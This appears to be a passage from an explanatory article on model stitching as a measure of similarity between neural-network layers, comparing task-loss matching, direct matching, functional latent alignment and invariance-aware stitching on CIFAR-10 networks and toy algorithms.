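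Hernandez and colleagues had already found stitches between layers that should do different jobs. They trained 16 ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every block of the sender to every block of the receiver.

A layer in the sender could feed almost any layer at an earlier relative depth in the receiver. For example, a layer three quarters of the way through one network could feed a layer a quarter of the way through another, and the hybrid would still be about 90% accurate. They had expected each layer to match one or two layers at a similar depth.

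A simple explanation is that late layers have already separated the classes into clusters, so the stitch can give the receiver any early activations that lead to the right answer. Stitching an early layer into a late one is harder because the hybrid skips some of the processing. *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* (Traft, 2026) used more complex, nonlinear adapters to bridge such gaps. These adapters may do some of the missing processing themselves, which makes them useful for building networks but a poor test of similarity.

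Hernandez and colleagues proposed two possible explanations: the networks might preserve more detail than researchers had assumed, or the stitch might "hack" the receiver with activations unlike those it normally processes. To test the second, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own. The distances were usually larger with task-loss matching than with direct matching, but by less than they had predicted, so they drew no firm conclusion. Their directly matched stitches failed to reach high accuracy even with 30 passes through the training data instead of four.

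Balogh and Jelasity found stronger evidence of unusual activations. For each layer, they trained a separate network to recognise activations that the receiver wouldn't normally produce. They measured its performance as the probability that it rated a stitched activation as more unusual than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For most pairs of layers joined by task-loss matching, the value was close to 1. Directly matched stitches that scored well usually produced normal activations.

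They also tested whether stitching could identify a layer by finding the layer most similar to it. The correct match is the layer itself when comparing a network with itself, and the layer in the same position when comparing two networks trained from different starting weights. The table gives the percentage of layers identified correctly in ResNet-18 and in ViT-Ti, a small Transformer for images.

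| Method | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, two networks | ViT-Ti, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by error of fit | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |

Task-loss matching failed within the same network even though the stitch started from the identity map, which leaves activations unchanged. Training for task accuracy moved the stitch away from this perfect match. But the percentages may exaggerate the problem, because a layer fails the test if another layer's hybrid is even slightly more accurate, and many hybrids were nearly as accurate as the original network. The unusual activations are therefore more informative than the failed rankings.

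### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to restrict the stitch further. Smith and colleagues penalised the size of its weights and stitched a colour classifier into a digit classifier trained on the same images. With a weak penalty, the hybrid was at least 99.9% accurate at every cut. Stronger penalties blocked some of these stitches, but they also stopped the colour classifier from being stitched into itself, so limiting the size of the weights doesn't separate the two cues.

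#### Direct matching

Direct matching trains the stitch without labels, which prevents the most extreme results. With plain coloured squares, training would push the stitch to reproduce whatever activations the Greyscale receiver produces for a red square, and would not push red towards 0. Direct matching wouldn't work with random vectors, because the receiver would have no image to process and so no activations for the stitch to match.

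The Colour and Digit networks are a harder case. In the Correlated set, every red image shows a 0, so the receiver's activations for red images are its activations for 0s. If the receiver's late layers group the activations for each digit into a tight cluster, a linear map from the colour clusters can reproduce those activations closely. Direct matching should then succeed too, even though the networks use different cues.

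Athanasiadis and colleagues presented experiments at ICML 2026 that support this expectation. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 photographs with added pixels whose colour gave away the class. Without those pixels, the sender did only slightly better than chance. They stitched the sender into a receiver trained on the ordinary photographs, using images with the added pixels to train and test the stitch. Direct matching showed little similarity at some earlier cuts in several designs, but high similarity at the late ones.

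To measure similarity, they compared the hybrid's class probabilities h with the receiver's own probabilities g:

agreement = (g · h) / max(g · g, h · h)

For two classes, g = (0.9, 0.1) and h = (0.8, 0.2) give an agreement score of 0.74/0.82, or about 90%. This score compares the hybrid's answers with the receiver's, including the wrong ones, whereas the stitching penalty compares accuracies.

#### Functional latent alignment

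Because direct matching ignores which differences affect the receiver, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, propose matching the later layers as well. Write B_l(x) for the receiver's own activations at layer l and H_l(x) for the hybrid's. The stitch minimises the average relative error over n layers, from the cut to the last layer before the classifier:

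(1/n) · Σ_l E[ ‖H_l(x) − B_l(x)‖ / ‖B_l(x)‖ ]

Suppose one stitch has relative errors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 at three successive layers, and another has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Direct matching ranks the second stitch higher because its error at the cut is smaller. Functional latent alignment ranks the first higher because its average error is lower, at 0.15 compared with 0.3. This method doesn't use the labels or the receiver's final output, so that the stitch can't be fitted to oddities in how the receiver separates classes.

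The first version of the work found that functional latent alignment was less likely than task-loss matching to indicate similarities that didn't exist. In one test, the researchers stitched together networks that were vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause errors. Task-loss matching on these examples lowered the hybrid's accuracy on ordinary images but made it partly resistant to adversarial ones, although neither original network had this resistance. Functional latent alignment didn't show this effect.

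It still found high similarity between distant layers, so the researchers attributed that pattern to the networks themselves, whereas Balogh and Jelasity had attributed it to task-loss matching. The two findings are compatible if late layers can supply what early layers need but task-loss matching exaggerates how closely they match.

The 2026 version is less favourable to functional latent alignment. On the sender trained with pixel shortcuts, this objective gave high similarity at deep cuts, as the others did, and it also used shortcuts that neither network had seen in training. The Correlated digits illustrate why this can happen. If the stitch can turn each colour into the receiver's usual activations for the matching digit, all the later activations will match too, so adding them to the objective changes little.

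#### Invariance-aware stitching

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore changed the images used to train the stitch. Their method looks for images that the sender treats as the same and checks whether the receiver does too.

1. Take a training image x and record the sender's activations at the cut.
2. Start from random pixels and adjust them for 200 steps, until the resulting image x′ gives nearly the same activations in the sender.
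3. Train the stitch on such images, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.
4. Test the hybrid on ordinary images.

This could work, for example, with a sender that relies on colour and a receiver that relies on shape. Starting from a 0 on a red background, the search might find a red image with no recognisable digit. The sender would respond to both images in the same way, but the receiver's responses would differ. The stitch would learn to map the sender's response to red onto the receiver's response to a meaningless shape, so the hybrid would fail on real 0s.

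To test the method, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a network with different starting weights, a network that learned its features without labels, and the network trained with pixel shortcuts. With ordinary stitching, all four showed high agreement at deep cuts. With the new method, agreement fell more sharply from each sender to the next, and it quickly dropped to chance for the network trained with pixel shortcuts.

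The method works with direct matching, functional latent alignment or soft-label matching, which trains the hybrid to reproduce the receiver's output probabilities. It doesn't help ordinary task-loss matching, because that uses the original image's label for x′ and doesn't use the receiver's response to x′.

Another experiment measured how much the stitch used shortcuts that neither network had seen. The researchers added class-coloured pixels only when training the stitch, then tested it with the colours assigned to the wrong classes. With ordinary stitching, agreement with the receiver dropped under every objective, so the stitch had been using the pixels. With the new method, the drop was much smaller and often close to zero, though stitches trained with soft-label matching still used the pixels somewhat more than those trained with the other objectives.

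These are the best results so far on networks with known cues, but the generated images could also make similar networks look different. Networks trained the same way from different starting weights scored lower than a network stitched into itself. Vision networks are known to develop their own blind spots, and a search that starts from random pixels may find those instead of differences in the cues the networks use on photographs. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples agreed with each other more than ordinary networks did, which fits this explanation.

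With soft-label matching on ViT-Base, a larger image Transformer, the method also failed a basic check because it didn't recover the correct stitch between a network and itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues found no objective that was best in every architecture. They note that they can't say which setting reflects functional similarity most faithfully without an independent measure of it.

### Separating algorithms that use the same inputs

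Colour and shape networks use different features of an image. A method that separates them may still fail to separate two algorithms that use the same inputs and reach the same answers, such as those of Ann and Bill, the clerks who add tax to a bill at different stages.

If Ann sends her taxed prices to Bill, none of the remedies detects the difference. Direct matching is already exact, so functional latent alignment succeeds too. Invariance-aware stitching also succeeds, because Ann's prices identify the original bill and she never treats two different bills as the same.

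In the opposite direction, Bill treats items priced at 10, 20 and 30 as equivalent to three items at 20, since both have a subtotal of 60. Ann's slips would be 12, 24 and 36 for the first set and 24, 24 and 24 for the second. Methods that compare activations at the cut can detect this difference, but soft-label matching can't, because both sets of slips lead to a total of 72. A useful test therefore has to compare intermediate values and run in both directions.

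For clock and pizza networks, invariance-aware stitching adds nothing if it searches only pairs of whole numbers from the training data. It could add something if it also searched embeddings that don't belong to any number. For example, doubling the first embedding and halving the second leaves an ideal clock's result unchanged because it multiplies the two, but can change a pizza's result because it averages them.

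For 1 + 3 on a clock face, the codes are (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1) before the change and (1.73, 1) and (0, 0.5) after it. The clock algorithm still gives 4. The pizza algorithm now gets an average of (0.87, 0.75), which points at about 41°. Doubling that angle gives 82°, and the nearest number is 3, at 90°. The two algorithms agree on every ordinary sum but disagree on this artificial input, so even soft-label matching could detect the difference.

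Invariance-aware stitching is therefore the only one of these remedies that could distinguish a clock network from a pizza network by their outputs, provided researchers count behaviour on artificial inputs as part of the algorithm. Real clock networks don't multiply perfectly, so the test would need a baseline from pairs of clock networks.

None of the remedies would separate the two linear networks, one of which computes a sum and a difference before the cut and the other after it. A linear map converts either hidden layer into the other, so every remedy would give a perfect match in both directions, even on artificial inputs. Intervening on the hidden values, such as by setting one to zero, does separate the networks.
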